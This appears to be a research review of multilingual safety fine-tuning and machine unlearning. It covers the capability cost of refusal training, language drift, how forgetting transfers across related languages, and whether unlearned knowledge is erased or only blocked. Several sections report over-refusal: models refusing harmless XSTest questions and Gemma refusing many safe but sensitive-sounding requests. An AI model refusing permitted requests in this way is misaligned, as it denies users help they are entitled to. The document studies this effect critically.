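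The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Most of the languages that Wang and colleagues tested have plenty of training text. The main exception is Yoruba, in which models were already poor at refusing, though removing the English direction weakened their refusals further. Oppong and colleagues measured internal activity rather than actual refusals, and they looked at later layers than the one where Wang's team found the closest match in a Llama model. They may therefore have underestimated how much the languages share, but probably not by enough to make Hausa resemble German.

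Script can't explain why Twi, Hausa and Swahili are only weakly linked to refusal, because all three use the Latin alphabet, as English does. A shortage of training text is the likelier cause. If so, speakers of these languages could get less protection from English safety training and still experience its side effects. This is because the link to refusal develops in the middle layers, while the push towards replying in English acts mainly on the last layers.

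## What does safety fine-tuning cost a model in each language?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can weaken its reasoning or other general abilities, even when training and testing are both in English. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. In other languages, how much loss researchers find depends heavily on what they test. For example, a model may keep its exam scores but stop replying in the user's language.

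### The cost in English

The name "safety tax" comes from *Safety Tax*, a paper on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. One of them, s1.1-32B, averaged 63% on three tests of maths and science but gave harmful answers to 60% of dangerous questions. Training it on 1,000 examples, each with a harmful question, a short stock line of reasoning and a refusal, reduced harmful answers to under 1%. It also lowered the average test score to 32%, below the 41% scored by the ordinary Qwen model behind s1.1, which had no special training in reasoning. Examples with long reasoning before the refusal lowered the average only to 56%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of the dangerous questions.

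Xie, Huang and colleagues suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own (*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Training a smaller version of s1.1, with 7 billion weights, on the short refusals cut its average on four reasoning tests from 57.8% to 18.5%. When they had the model restate the same examples in its own words and trained it on those instead, the average fell only to 48.7%, and the model still gave safe answers to 96% of harmful prompts.

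In runs with 600 examples each, accuracy rose from 29% to 66% as the share of restated examples went from 0% to 100%. The model's answers to maths problems also stayed closer to the original model's. This fits the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that models forget more the further their answers drift. But restating also replaced one stock line of reasoning with many different ones, so variety may have helped too.

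Training on the short refusals also made the 7-billion-weight model refuse harmless questions. Before the training, it answered every question in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Afterwards, it answered only about half. Training on ten examples caused nearly the same over-refusal and raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 38% to 89%. A model evidently needs very little training to start refusing, but its reasoning kept getting worse as Xie and colleagues added more examples.

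Larger models may lose less ability. On one maths test, training on the short refusals lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score from 81% to 10% and the 32-billion-weight model's from 93% to 74%. A difference like this would be expected if capacity were limited. However, *Safety Tax* reported a fall from 92% to 49% for the same larger model and the same kind of data, so it is uncertain whether size helps.

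### Refusal training in twelve languages

The most direct evidence about other languages comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues, whose Czech result has been the main example so far. They studied English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

They trained two sizes of the refusal-free Llama, with 8 and 70 billion weights, on different mixtures of languages. These are results for the smaller model before and after training on English refusals alone:

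| Language | Exam score (%) | Replies in the right language (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 56.0 → 56.0 | 100 → 100 | 73 → 0.4 |
| German | 53.4 → 53.8 | 88 → 45 | 26 → 2 |
| Polish | 48.7 → 48.8 | 91 → 76 | 79 → 2 |
| Czech | 49.9 → 49.8 | 82 → 41 | 59 → 2 |
| Slovak | not tested | 74 → 23 | 62 → 4 |
| Slovenian | not tested | 87 → 44 | 58 → 2 |
| Lithuanian | 40.9 → 41.0 | 90 → 58 | 42 → 3 |

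Fine-tuning on English refusals made the model safer in every language and barely changed its Global MMLU exam scores. But language consistency fell by 41 to 50 percentage points in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

How often the model already switched into another language before fine-tuning predicts the losses better than a language's closeness to English does. The five languages with at least 97% consistency beforehand lost less than 15 points each, and the other seven lost between 15 and 50. German belongs to the same branch of the language family as English but lost over 40 points, while Spanish, which is more distantly related, lost none. German also has plenty of training text, so a shortage doesn't explain its loss.

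Much of that slipping began when someone removed the model's refusals. Meta's original 8-billion-parameter Llama, with its safety training intact, replied in the right language at least 98% of the time in each of the twelve languages. Safety training therefore doesn't have to cause this problem, and the altered model may have been unusually fragile.

The figures also seem to come from replies to harmful test requests, and by then most of those replies were refusals. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, replied in German to only 1% of harmful German requests, because it nearly always gave the same one-line refusal in English. The smaller Llama may also have started refusing in English.

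The 70-billion-parameter model replied in the right language at least 99% of the time both before and after the English training. But after the training it was less safe than the smaller model in some languages, and still gave harmful answers to 20% of the Slovenian requests and 14% of the Slovak ones. The smaller model may have been safer in those languages partly because it switched to English, the language in which it had learned to refuse.

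### What an exam score can miss

Software usually scores a multiple-choice exam by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the most probable letter as the model's answer. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after a Czech question. If refusal training makes an English opening such as "I" much more likely, they might fall to 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. A is still the most probable letter, so the score stays the same, even though the model would now probably begin a freely written reply in English.

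Stable exam scores are good evidence that the model kept its factual knowledge in Czech, but the graded writing tasks are a better test of whether it can still write in the language.

After the English-only training, the smaller model's average score for correctness (whether it did what the task required) fell from 2.05 to 1.14 out of 5 in the six languages with less training text. In the other six, it rose slightly, from 3.76 to 3.95. The drop looks like the strongest sign of a real loss of competence.

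The published marks contain suspicious repetitions. The starting model has identical marks for fluency and correctness in all six weaker languages, as does the model trained without English in the six stronger ones. Two separate judgements are very unlikely to match this often. The article says fluency fell more in the weaker languages, but its table shows their average fluency rising from 2.04 to about 2.45 in three of the four training mixtures. The size of the loss is unclear until someone repeats the grading.

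Some of the weakness also predates the refusal training. In the weaker languages, the original small Llama scored higher when a separate model translated the task into English and the reply back.

### Do related languages suffer more?

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller model on refusals in one language at a time, which allows a direct comparison between related and unrelated languages. The table gives the percentage of replies in the right language after some of these runs:

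| Training language | Polish | Czech | Slovak | Lithuanian | Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 82 | 74 | 90 | 82 |
| Italian | 91 | 92 | 79 | 89 | 71 |
| French | 25 | 13 | 8 | 24 | 23 |
| English | 76 | 41 | 23 | 58 | 53 |
| Czech | 24 | 46 | 25 | 50 | 33 |
| Slovak | 42 | 65 | 48 | 43 | 20 |
| Lithuanian | 5 | 8 | 5 | 57 | 11 |
| Latvian | 19 | 24 | 16 | 63 | 52 |

Lithuanian and Latvian are the only surviving Baltic languages, and they give opposite results. Training in Lithuanian reduced Latvian consistency to 11%, lower than training in any other language did. But training in Latvian left Lithuanian consistency at 63%, higher than training in Lithuanian itself did.

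The Slavic languages don't show a clear pattern either. Averaged over Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, consistency was 32% after training in another Slavic language and 36% after training in a non-Slavic language. That small difference depends on the Italian and Portuguese training runs, which did very little damage. Without them, the average for non-Slavic languages drops to 22%, and training in another Slavic language appears less damaging.

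The choice of training language mattered much more than its language family. Consistency across the six Slavic and Baltic languages averaged 84% before training, 83% after training in Italian, and 16% after training in French, even though Italian and French are both Romance languages. The quality of the examples doesn't obviously explain such differences. A reviewer judged about three-quarters of the "rejected" answers to be dangerous in both Italian and Lithuanian, yet training in those two languages had nearly opposite effects. Each language had only one training run, so chance may have played a large part.

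These runs also weaken a simpler explanation for the Czech case, that the model drifted into English because all its examples were in English. After training on German refusals alone, it replied in German only 17% of the time, down from 88%, so English examples can't be necessary for the effect. When the training covered all twelve languages equally, its rate of replying in French fell from 98% to 22%.

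The DPO formula allows for this, because the gap between the refusal and the harmful answer can widen even if both become less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of a German refusal and cuts the probability of the harmful German answer to a hundredth of what it was:

log(0.5) − log(0.01) ≈ 3.9

With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52 even though both German answers become less likely. The probability they lose has to go to other replies, and some could go to a refusal in English. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain how training on German examples could make a model less likely to reply in German.

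Relatedness doesn't clearly predict how well safety carries over between languages either. In tests by Krasnodębska and colleagues, a model gave harmful answers to 5.6% of Czech requests after safety training in Polish, compared with 2.4% after English and 1.9% after French. They still conclude that safety carries over better between related languages, and give Polish and Czech as an example. Related languages did often get similar scores after the same training, but that doesn't show that training in one protects the other.

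### How helpful is the model on harmless requests?

A model can reply in the right language and still be less useful, for example by refusing a harmless question or leaving out practical details. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured this by comparing safety-trained models with copies whose refusals someone had removed. Both versions answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a third model judged which answer was more helpful. The comparison gives two quantities for each language:

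Safety Cost = how often the judge prefers the copy without refusals

extra cost = Safety Cost in that language − Safety Cost in English

A tie counts as half a win for each side, so a Safety Cost of 50% means that the two versions were equally helpful. Below 50%, the safety-trained model did better. These are the results for English and the average for Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai:

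| Model | English | Other languages | Extra cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) | 18% | 37% | +19 |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion) | 28% | 39% | +11 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| Qwen3 (32 billion) | 57% | 47% | −10 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use languages other than English consistently fare worse from safety training, but this is clearly true of only two of the four models. Even for those two, the judge preferred the safety-trained version more often than not in every group. Its advantage was smaller outside English, which is a milder problem than a net loss of helpfulness.

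They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training not taking effect in other languages. Their test with harmful requests gives this explanation little support, because the safety-trained Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 7% of the requests in English and to between 3% and 10% in the other languages.

Refusals explain much of the extra drop in performance on the hardest set of requests. Gemma refused 22% of them in English, 33% in Korean, 46% in French and 53% in Vietnamese, while the copy without refusals refused none. Gemma refused more often in French than in Korean, even though French is much closer to English, so closeness to English didn't determine how often it refused unnecessarily.

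On the easier requests, refusals were rarer, and the judge mostly preferred answers with more usable detail or wider coverage. For example, when both versions explained how to test security cameras, the safety-trained model listed ten steps and the other fourteen, and the judge slightly preferred the longer list. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the extra penalty shrank from 19 to 13 points for Gemma and from 11 to 8 for Qwen2.5, so the judge's preference for longer answers can explain only part of it.

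They also gave the models ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous, and the gap fell to 6 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. If safety training had damaged these models' Korean or Arabic in general, the gap should have remained. It seems to come more from excessive caution around sensitive subjects than from weaker command of the language.

Removing refusals can also damage a model, so the altered copy is an imperfect stand-in for one that never had safety training. Yoon and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model. Both learned from the same 60,000 ordinary examples, split equally among six languages. One copy also received 20,000 more examples of the same kind, while the other received 20,000 safety examples in English.

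Training on English safety examples made the model less helpful in English, where the Safety Cost was 57.9%. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, the Safety Cost averaged 41.6%, meaning the judge usually preferred the safety-trained copy. The average excludes Korean because the small models often wrote garbled Korean. If suppressing harmful answers in English harmed other languages more, we would expect the opposite result. The copy without safety training had also had more practice in those four languages, which should have given it an advantage.

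None of the four languages is closely related to English, and each comes from a different family, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have gotten worse in German or Dutch. It also used one small model from a family whose released version shows the same pattern, so the result may not hold for Gemma or Llama.

### Training that spares other languages

Earlier work had found that English-centred training can help other languages. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. This training covers much more than safety. On a multiple-choice reading test in nine languages, most scores improved and none fell significantly.

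A second test required the models to write out an answer found in a passage, and the results were less consistent. Two assistants, Tülu and Starling, improved in most languages, but a third, Zephyr, got significantly worse in six of the nine. As with the exam scores in the Czech case, the multiple-choice scores had not shown a problem that appeared when the model had to write.

Ryan and colleagues traced much of the difference to the training data. Tülu's developers had meant to use English, but about 13% of their examples were in other languages, compared with 0.1% of Zephyr's. All the assistants got worse at the writing test in Bengali, a language with only 71 examples in Tülu's data. Unintended examples in a language may therefore have helped preserve a model's ability in it, though the comparison is between different models and datasets and isn't a controlled experiment.

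Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, found a way to spread refusals across languages without a general loss of ability. Their method uses two copies of the same model, a "student" and a "teacher". The student gets a harmful request in, for example, Bengali. The teacher gets it in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and nobody has to write any refusals.

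Here are the results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, averaged across languages:

| Training | Unsafe or unusable replies | Exam score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8% | 17.7% | 20.8% |
| DPO | 8% | 41.5% | 53.1% |
| Self-distillation | 2% | 48.2% | 58.1% |

Supervised fine-tuning severely hurt this model's performance, but DPO lowered the scores of three other models by no more than a point. Evidently, even standard safety-tuning methods don't always cause a large drop in performance.

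The experiments also suggest that training a model on its own words is not enough to protect it from damage. When Qin and colleagues showed the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and instruction, Llama's exam score fell to 18.6%, even though the student was still training on its own answers. The behaviour that the teacher steered it towards must therefore have mattered too.

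Safety scores can depend on language ability. After one version of the training, 64% of Qwen3's Swahili replies still counted as failures, but only 7% of all its Swahili replies were unsafe. The other 57% were unusable, mostly because the model couldn't write a valid Swahili answer. It was just as poor at Swahili before the training, so the training didn't cause this.

The reported lack of general loss is based on average scores. The exam covers 15 languages, so a 15-point drop in one language would lower the average by only one point, and small gains in other languages could offset it. Neither the exam nor the maths test measures whether the model still replies in the user's language.

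## When a model is made to forget a fact in one language, do related languages forget it too?

Unlearning targets particular facts, whereas safety training suppresses something broad, such as a willingness to answer dangerous questions. Researchers therefore know exactly what a model should lose through unlearning and can ask about it in any language, which makes unlearning the cleanest test of whether suppression spreads more to related languages than to unrelated ones. Forgetting the targeted fact in related languages is usually intended, so researchers have to look for harm in the loss of other facts or fluency.

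### Forgetting invented authors

Most of this research uses TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which Maini and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City in 1956. Because the authors don't exist, a model is very unlikely to have read about them. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, then train it to forget a few (the forget set) while remembering the others (the retain set). They can also train a second model on the retain set alone to see how a model answers when it never learned the forgotten facts.

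Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU from English into German, Turkish, Russian and Chinese. German shares both a language family and an alphabet with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian shares only the family (more distantly than German does), and Chinese shares neither. They taught the facts to Qwen2.5-7B in one language, made it forget two authors in one language, and questioned it in all five. The unlearning minimised this quantity:

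loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss

The forget loss is the DPO formula from the Czech case, with the same β of 0.1. The "rejected" answer is the true one, and the "chosen" answer is a reply such as "I'm not sure." The retain loss is the KL divergence from the model as it was before unlearning, measured on questions about other authors. The researchers set λ to 1 and used ten retain questions for every forget question. The retain questions are in the same language as the forget questions, so the formula doesn't directly protect other languages.

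Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 100 according to whether they meant the same as the true ones. Human reviewers checked a sample of its judgements and agreed with 89% of them.

### Sharing an alphabet matters more than sharing a family

The table shows how scores changed when Xiang and colleagues asked about the forgotten authors in the language the model had learned about them in. Other combinations are less informative. For example, a model taught in English scored only 10 to 15 in the other languages before the forgetting, so those scores could not fall much.

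| Facts learned in | Score before | After English unlearning | After German | After Turkish | After Russian | After Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

In the Turkish row, the model starts with 99 points. Unlearning in Turkish removes 95 of them, as intended, and unlearning in English removes 55.

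Xiang and colleagues conclude that family and script both matter, and that forgetting spreads most between languages that share both. Their numbers support this only in part. English unlearning should have affected German, which shares both with English, more than Turkish, which shares only the script. But the German score fell by 41 points and the Turkish score by 55. Scores on facts learned in English fell about equally after German unlearning (17 points) and Turkish unlearning (16 points), though the 16-point figure has a 95% interval of 13 points either way, so there could still be a real difference. The best evidence for family is that English unlearning lowered the score by 10 points in Russian, which is related to English, and left the Chinese score unchanged. Yet the drop in Turkish, which is unrelated to English, was more than five times the drop in Russian.

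They also report that forgetting spreads more from languages with a lot of training text, such as English and Chinese. Unlearning in English lowered scores in the other four languages by about 27 points on average, but unlearning in Chinese lowered them by only 8, less than German (14) or Russian (9).

To make the languages easier to compare, Xiang and colleagues also taught the model the facts in all five languages at once, after which it scored 92 to 100 in each. Unlearning the facts in English, German or Turkish then lowered scores in the other two by 28 to 49 points, while no other pair of languages showed a loss of more than 21. Averaged over both directions, the loss was 42 points for English and German, 41 for English and Turkish, and 29 for German and Turkish. Being related therefore made little or no difference among these three languages, which share an alphabet. Russian, which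 is related to English and German, lost more than Chinese after unlearning in either of them, as expected if relatedness matters. But it also lost more after unlearning in Turkish, which is related to neither Russian nor Chinese.

Google's Gemma 2 gave a similar result in a single run. Unlearning in English removed 76 of the model's 82 points in Turkish and 70 of its 97 points in German.

Script probably matters partly because these facts are full of names. A name like Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti looks nearly the same in English, German and Turkish, but is written in different characters in Russian and Chinese. The effect might be smaller for facts that don't depend on names.

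Script also mattered in a study of other languages. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught three small models facts in six languages, trained them to forget in three, and tested them in the other three. With English, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, the models tested in the untrained languages kept 41 to 54% of what they should have forgotten. With English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish and Vietnamese, which all use the Latin alphabet, they kept 25 to 35%. Of those six languages, only English and German belong to the same family.

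Script can matter even within one language. Skow and colleagues trained models to forget facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters, with the answers still in the usual Devanagari script. For one such question, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.54 to less than 0.001. When the same question was written in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Across sixteen training runs, half with questions in each script, forgetting was stronger when the training and test questions used the same script. The two versions of Hindi have the same grammar and vocabulary, so similarity in these doesn't guarantee that forgetting will spread.

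### Similar grammar also helps forgetting spread

Dehghanpour Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, tested ten languages: English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. They taught the TOFU facts to Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion weights, in all ten languages, and then made it forget two authors in one of them. They compared three unlearning methods. The simplest is Gradient Difference (GradDiff):

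loss = −(loss on the forget set) + (loss on the retain set)

Training lowers this quantity by making the model worse at the forget set, and nothing in the formula tells it when to stop. A variant, GradDiff-KL, adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) replaces the forget term with one that levels off:

loss = (2/β) · log( 1 + (p/p₀)^β )

Here p is the probability of the true answer and p₀ is its probability under a frozen reference model. Once p is far below p₀, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to lower p further.

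The next table gives the probability of the right answer to English questions about the forgotten authors. It was 0.98 before unlearning and 0.09 in a model that had never learned about them.

| Unlearning language | GradDiff | GradDiff-KL | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| French | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Indonesian | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Russian | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
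| Hindi | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues conclude that forgetting mostly stays in the language used for unlearning. This fits the NPO results well, but after GradDiff-KL unlearning in French, Indonesian or Korean, the model was about as unlikely to give the right answer in English as if it had never learned the fact. Ancestry doesn't explain which languages affected English most. Korean is unrelated to English and had a large effect under the first two methods, while Hindi belongs to the same broad family as English and had very little.

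To find out which similarities mattered, the researchers compared all 90 ordered pairs of different languages with a database of language features. Forgetting spread more between languages with similar syntax, meaning the way they build sentences, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for:

0.35² ≈ 0.12 and 0.40² ≈ 0.16

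Syntax accounts for only about 12 to 16% of the differences between language pairs. The set of sounds a language uses accounts for 5 to 9%, and other features of its sound system for under 3%. The reported p-values are too low, because the 90 pairs reuse the same ten languages and are not independent.

Forgetting spread more between Japanese and Korean, which have very similar grammar, than from Arabic to Hebrew, which are in the same family. Linguists have not established that Japanese and Korean are related, and they use different scripts. GradDiff unlearning in Korean lowered the probability of the right Japanese answer from 0.91 to 0.34, and unlearning in Japanese lowered the Korean one from 0.93 to 0.29. Unlearning in Arabic lowered the Hebrew probability only from 0.92 to 0.64. Unlearning in English or Indonesian lowered it slightly more, to 0.61 and 0.56 respectively.

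Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also emphasise that forgetting can spread more in one direction than the other. Under GradDiff-KL, unlearning in Russian left the English probability at about 20% of its original value, while unlearning in English left the Russian one at 38%. The difference nearly disappears under GradDiff (46% and 50%) and NPO (85% and 84%), so it may be due more to one training method than to the two languages. Farsi and Arabic are a slightly better example, because unlearning in Farsi affected Arabic more than the reverse under all three methods, though the difference was very small under NPO.

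### Forgetting more than the model had learned

A model made to forget facts can also do worse on them than a model that never learned them. Retrieval-induced forgetting in people is also a drop below a baseline, so this would resemble it more closely than an ordinary loss would.

Skow and colleagues looked for this on a much larger scale. They taught each of their three models facts in one of 27 languages, made it forget them in the same language, and tested it in up to 174 combinations of language and script. They stopped training once a model had lost at least 95% of what it had gained in the training language, so that stronger methods would not look better merely because they had run for longer. They measured forgetting like this:

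removal = 100 × (p_taught − p_unlearned) / (p_taught − p_never)

The three terms are the probabilities of the right answer after learning, after unlearning, and in a model that never learned it. If they are 0.50, 0.06 and 0.10, the removal is 100 × 0.44 / 0.40 = 110%, which means unlearning lowered the probability by more than learning raised it.

| Method | Removal in the training language | Average removal in other languages | Other languages with at least 90% removal |
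|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 82% | 30% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 111% | 71% |
| RMU | 100% | 64% | 18% |

SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it reads a question from the forget set. Both removed less in the untrained languages than in the training language. GradDiff removed more in the untrained languages, where the model performed worse on average than one that had never learned the facts.

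Of all the results in these studies, that one looks most like suppression below a normal level, but a simpler explanation is that the training ran too long. GradDiff has no natural stopping point, and the researchers decided when to stop by looking only at the training language. The percentages can also exaggerate small changes. If a model had gained only 0.05 in a language, a loss of 0.06 would count as 120% removal. The average also hides large differences between languages. In the language where forgetting was weakest, GradDiff left 26% of what the model had learned.

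The language of the answer also mattered. When Skow and colleagues translated only the question and kept the answer in the training language, all three methods removed 91 to 96% of the knowledge on average. For SimNPO and RMU, more knowledge survived when the answer was also translated. This fits evidence from Xiang and colleagues that unlearning mainly changes the model's later layers.

### What else do the other languages lose?

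Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning did very little damage to the facts the model was meant to keep. In the model that knew the facts in all five languages, unlearning in one language lowered the score for the retained authors by 3 to 5 points in that language and by no more than 2 in any other. Unlearning in English lowered the Turkish score by 49 points for the forgotten authors and by 1 point for the retained ones. However, the test covers only facts like those that the retain loss protected, so it might not detect worse writing or reasoning.

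The Aya Expanse results include clearer signs of damage. After GradDiff unlearning in Korean, the probability of right answers about retained authors fell by 0.22 in Korean, 0.14 in Japanese, and 0.05 to 0.08 in the other eight languages. After unlearning in Japanese, it fell by 0.15 in Korean and by no more than 0.08 in the other eight. This is the best evidence here that suppressing facts in one language does extra harm in a similar one, although Korean and Japanese are similar in grammar, not ancestry. The effect depends on the method, however. With NPO, which also removed less of the targeted knowledge, the probability fell by no more than 0.02 in any untrained language.

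Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also measured perplexity on ordinary web text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step, so a rise means the model has become worse at predicting the language. It tracks fluency more closely than a test of facts does.

| Unlearning language | Average rise | Language with the largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.55 | Indonesian (0.71) |
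| French | 1.02 | Indonesian (1.33) |
| Farsi | 1.44 | Farsi (2.57) |
| Arabic | 1.14 | Arabic (1.43) |
| Hindi | 1.25 | Farsi (1.56) |
| Hebrew | 0.88 | Hebrew (1.44) |
| Indonesian | 0.82 | Indonesian (1.45) |
| Japanese | 1.19 | Japanese (1.77) |
| Korean | 0.88 | Japanese (1.09) |
| Russian | 0.73 | Russian (1.12) |

In six cases, unlearning did the most damage in the language used for training. In the others, unlearning in Korean damaged Japanese most and unlearning in Hindi damaged Farsi most, as one would expect if similar languages were damaged more. Hindi and Farsi are also distantly related. But unlearning in English and unlearning in French both damaged Indonesian most, which shares their alphabet but isn't related to either.

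Some languages may be more easily damaged by unlearning than others. In a separate experiment with stereotypes, Japanese perplexity also rose substantially, whichever language the researchers used for unlearning. Perplexity also starts at different levels in different languages, so a rise of 1 can be serious in one language and minor in another. Finally, unlearning in Korean raised perplexity across languages, by 0.88 on average, so the rise of 1.09 for Japanese was not far above the average.

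Training a model to forget in every language might avoid damage to related languages, but the evidence is mixed. Skow and colleagues removed facts from all six of their languages this way, but the models produced more than five times as much degenerate text as after English-only unlearning and did worse on the facts they were meant to keep. When Xiang and colleagues unlearned in all five of their languages, scores on retained facts fell by only about a point in each. The two results may not conflict, because Xiang's team removed facts about only two authors, while Skow's removed a tenth of the set, and Xiang's team didn't report how often the model produced degenerate text.

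Unlearning can also make a model answer in the wrong language. After GradDiff unlearning in Indonesian, Aya Expanse tended to reply to Indonesian questions in English. Similarly, in the refusal experiments, a model trained on German refusals often stopped replying in German. Before unlearning, the three models that Skow and colleagues used kept to the requested language about 99% of the time. Afterwards, a judge found another language in 7 to 13% of their answers, depending on the model and the training languages.

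### Removing what all the languages share

The methods so far change whichever weights reduce the loss. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, used a more selective method called UNLEARN, which finds the part of the model that stores the facts and removes only that part. For each language, UNLEARN trains small weight changes that encode the facts and compares them with the changes for unrelated tasks. This comparison identifies a subspace specific to the facts, meaning a limited set of directions in which the weights can vary. UNLEARN then removes the part of the weights that lies along those directions. If the weights were (3, 4) and the only direction were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 4).

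Lizzo and Heck separated the directions shared by all the languages from those specific to each one. Removing the shared directions made the model forget the targeted facts in every language, while its general scores stayed high. Removing the directions specific to one language caused forgetting mainly in that language, with a modest loss of general ability there and almost none in the others.

Removing something common to every language predictably affects every language. The result for the leftover parts is more informative, because it suggests that a model also stores something about each fact separately for each language. But this experiment can't show whether related languages lose a fact together. To test this, researchers would need to remove directions that Spanish and Italian share with each other but not with Hindi.

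Lizzo and Heck did run ordinary tests on those languages, using UNLEARN in one and testing the others. These are the percentages of general ability that Llama 3 kept, measured by combining scores on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world:

| Unlearning language | English | Spanish | Italian | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97 | 86 | 85 | 69 |
| Spanish | 88 | 98 | 89 | 47 |
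| Italian | 95 | 88 | 92 | 53 |
| Hindi | 69 | 64 | 65 | 94 |

After unlearning in Spanish, the model lost 11% of its general ability in Italian and 53% in Hindi, the opposite of what the claim about related languages predicts. Hindi's fragility doesn't fully explain this, since unlearning in Hindi also damaged English, Spanish and Italian more than unlearning in one of those three damaged the others. Forgetting of the targeted facts, however, spread more between related languages. It spread among English, Spanish and Italian well enough to pass TOFU's statistical test, which checks whether a model's answers differ detectably from those of one that never learned the facts. Between Hindi and the other three, it failed the test in both directions.

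The combined score is a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of its parts does, so 47% does not mean that Hindi lost half of every part. The figures themselves may also be unreliable. When Lizzo and Heck compare two other models, Mixtral and its successor Magistral, all nine forgetting scores among English, Spanish and Italian are exactly 0.01 higher for Magistral. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce that pattern. Some results for other unlearning methods are also nearly identical in different models. The table is worth taking seriously only if someone else can reproduce it.

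Poor translation is a less likely explanation. In a follow-up, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) report that bilingual reviewers accepted 93 to 99% of a sample of translations in each language. They claim only that a model may pass a forgetting test in one language and fail it in another, which is narrower than the earlier paper's claim. They add that the effect's size may differ with other unlearning methods, and that facts a model learned in its original training may behave differently from invented ones.

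### How far can unlearning stand in for safety training?

Xiang and colleagues used training similar to the refusal training behind the Czech case, since both used DPO to favour a kind of refusal. But Krasnodębska and colleagues used thousands of refusals and no examples of what the model should keep, while Xiang and colleagues used 40 questions about two people and many more examples of what to keep. Refusal training could therefore do more unintended damage than the unlearning experiments suggest.

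How far suppression spreads across languages also depends on what is suppressed. A fact about one author can depend on the spelling of a name, whereas a model has to recognise a dangerous request however someone words it. In work closer to safety training, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained Aya Expanse to answer "Unknown" instead of choosing a stereotyped answer, for example when guessing a wealthy person's nationality. Training in English substantially reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. This result is more like that of English toxicity training, which spread widely, than the forgetting of facts, which was patchy. The effects of script and grammar on TOFU may therefore not predict how refusals spread.

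In the stereotype experiment, the model also tended to give neutral answers to questions that had nothing to do with stereotypes when training lacked an extra penalty for drifting from the original model on general questions. Similarly, models can refuse harmless requests after safety training.

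## Is the lost ability erased or only blocked?

The analogy with bilingual speakers holds only if fine-tuning has left the model's Czech intact and the model has merely stopped producing it. If fine-tuning has overwritten the Czech, there is nothing left to inhibit. Intact Czech would be consistent with inhibition, but also with other explanations.

### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence that an ability is only blocked is a repair that brings back facts the repair itself couldn't have taught the model. Fast relearning is also evidence, as it is in people, but only if the model learns faster than one that never had the ability. Researchers can also check whether the model's internal activity has changed or still contains the missing information. If none of these signs appears, the ability has probably been erased.

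All of these tests can mislead. Retraining a model on facts it seems to have forgotten may teach them again. Researchers may be able to read information inside a model that the model can't use. A failed recovery may only mean the method was too weak. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that when unlearning had made a model fail at almost everything, showing it five examples of the forgotten material didn't help, but brief retraining did.

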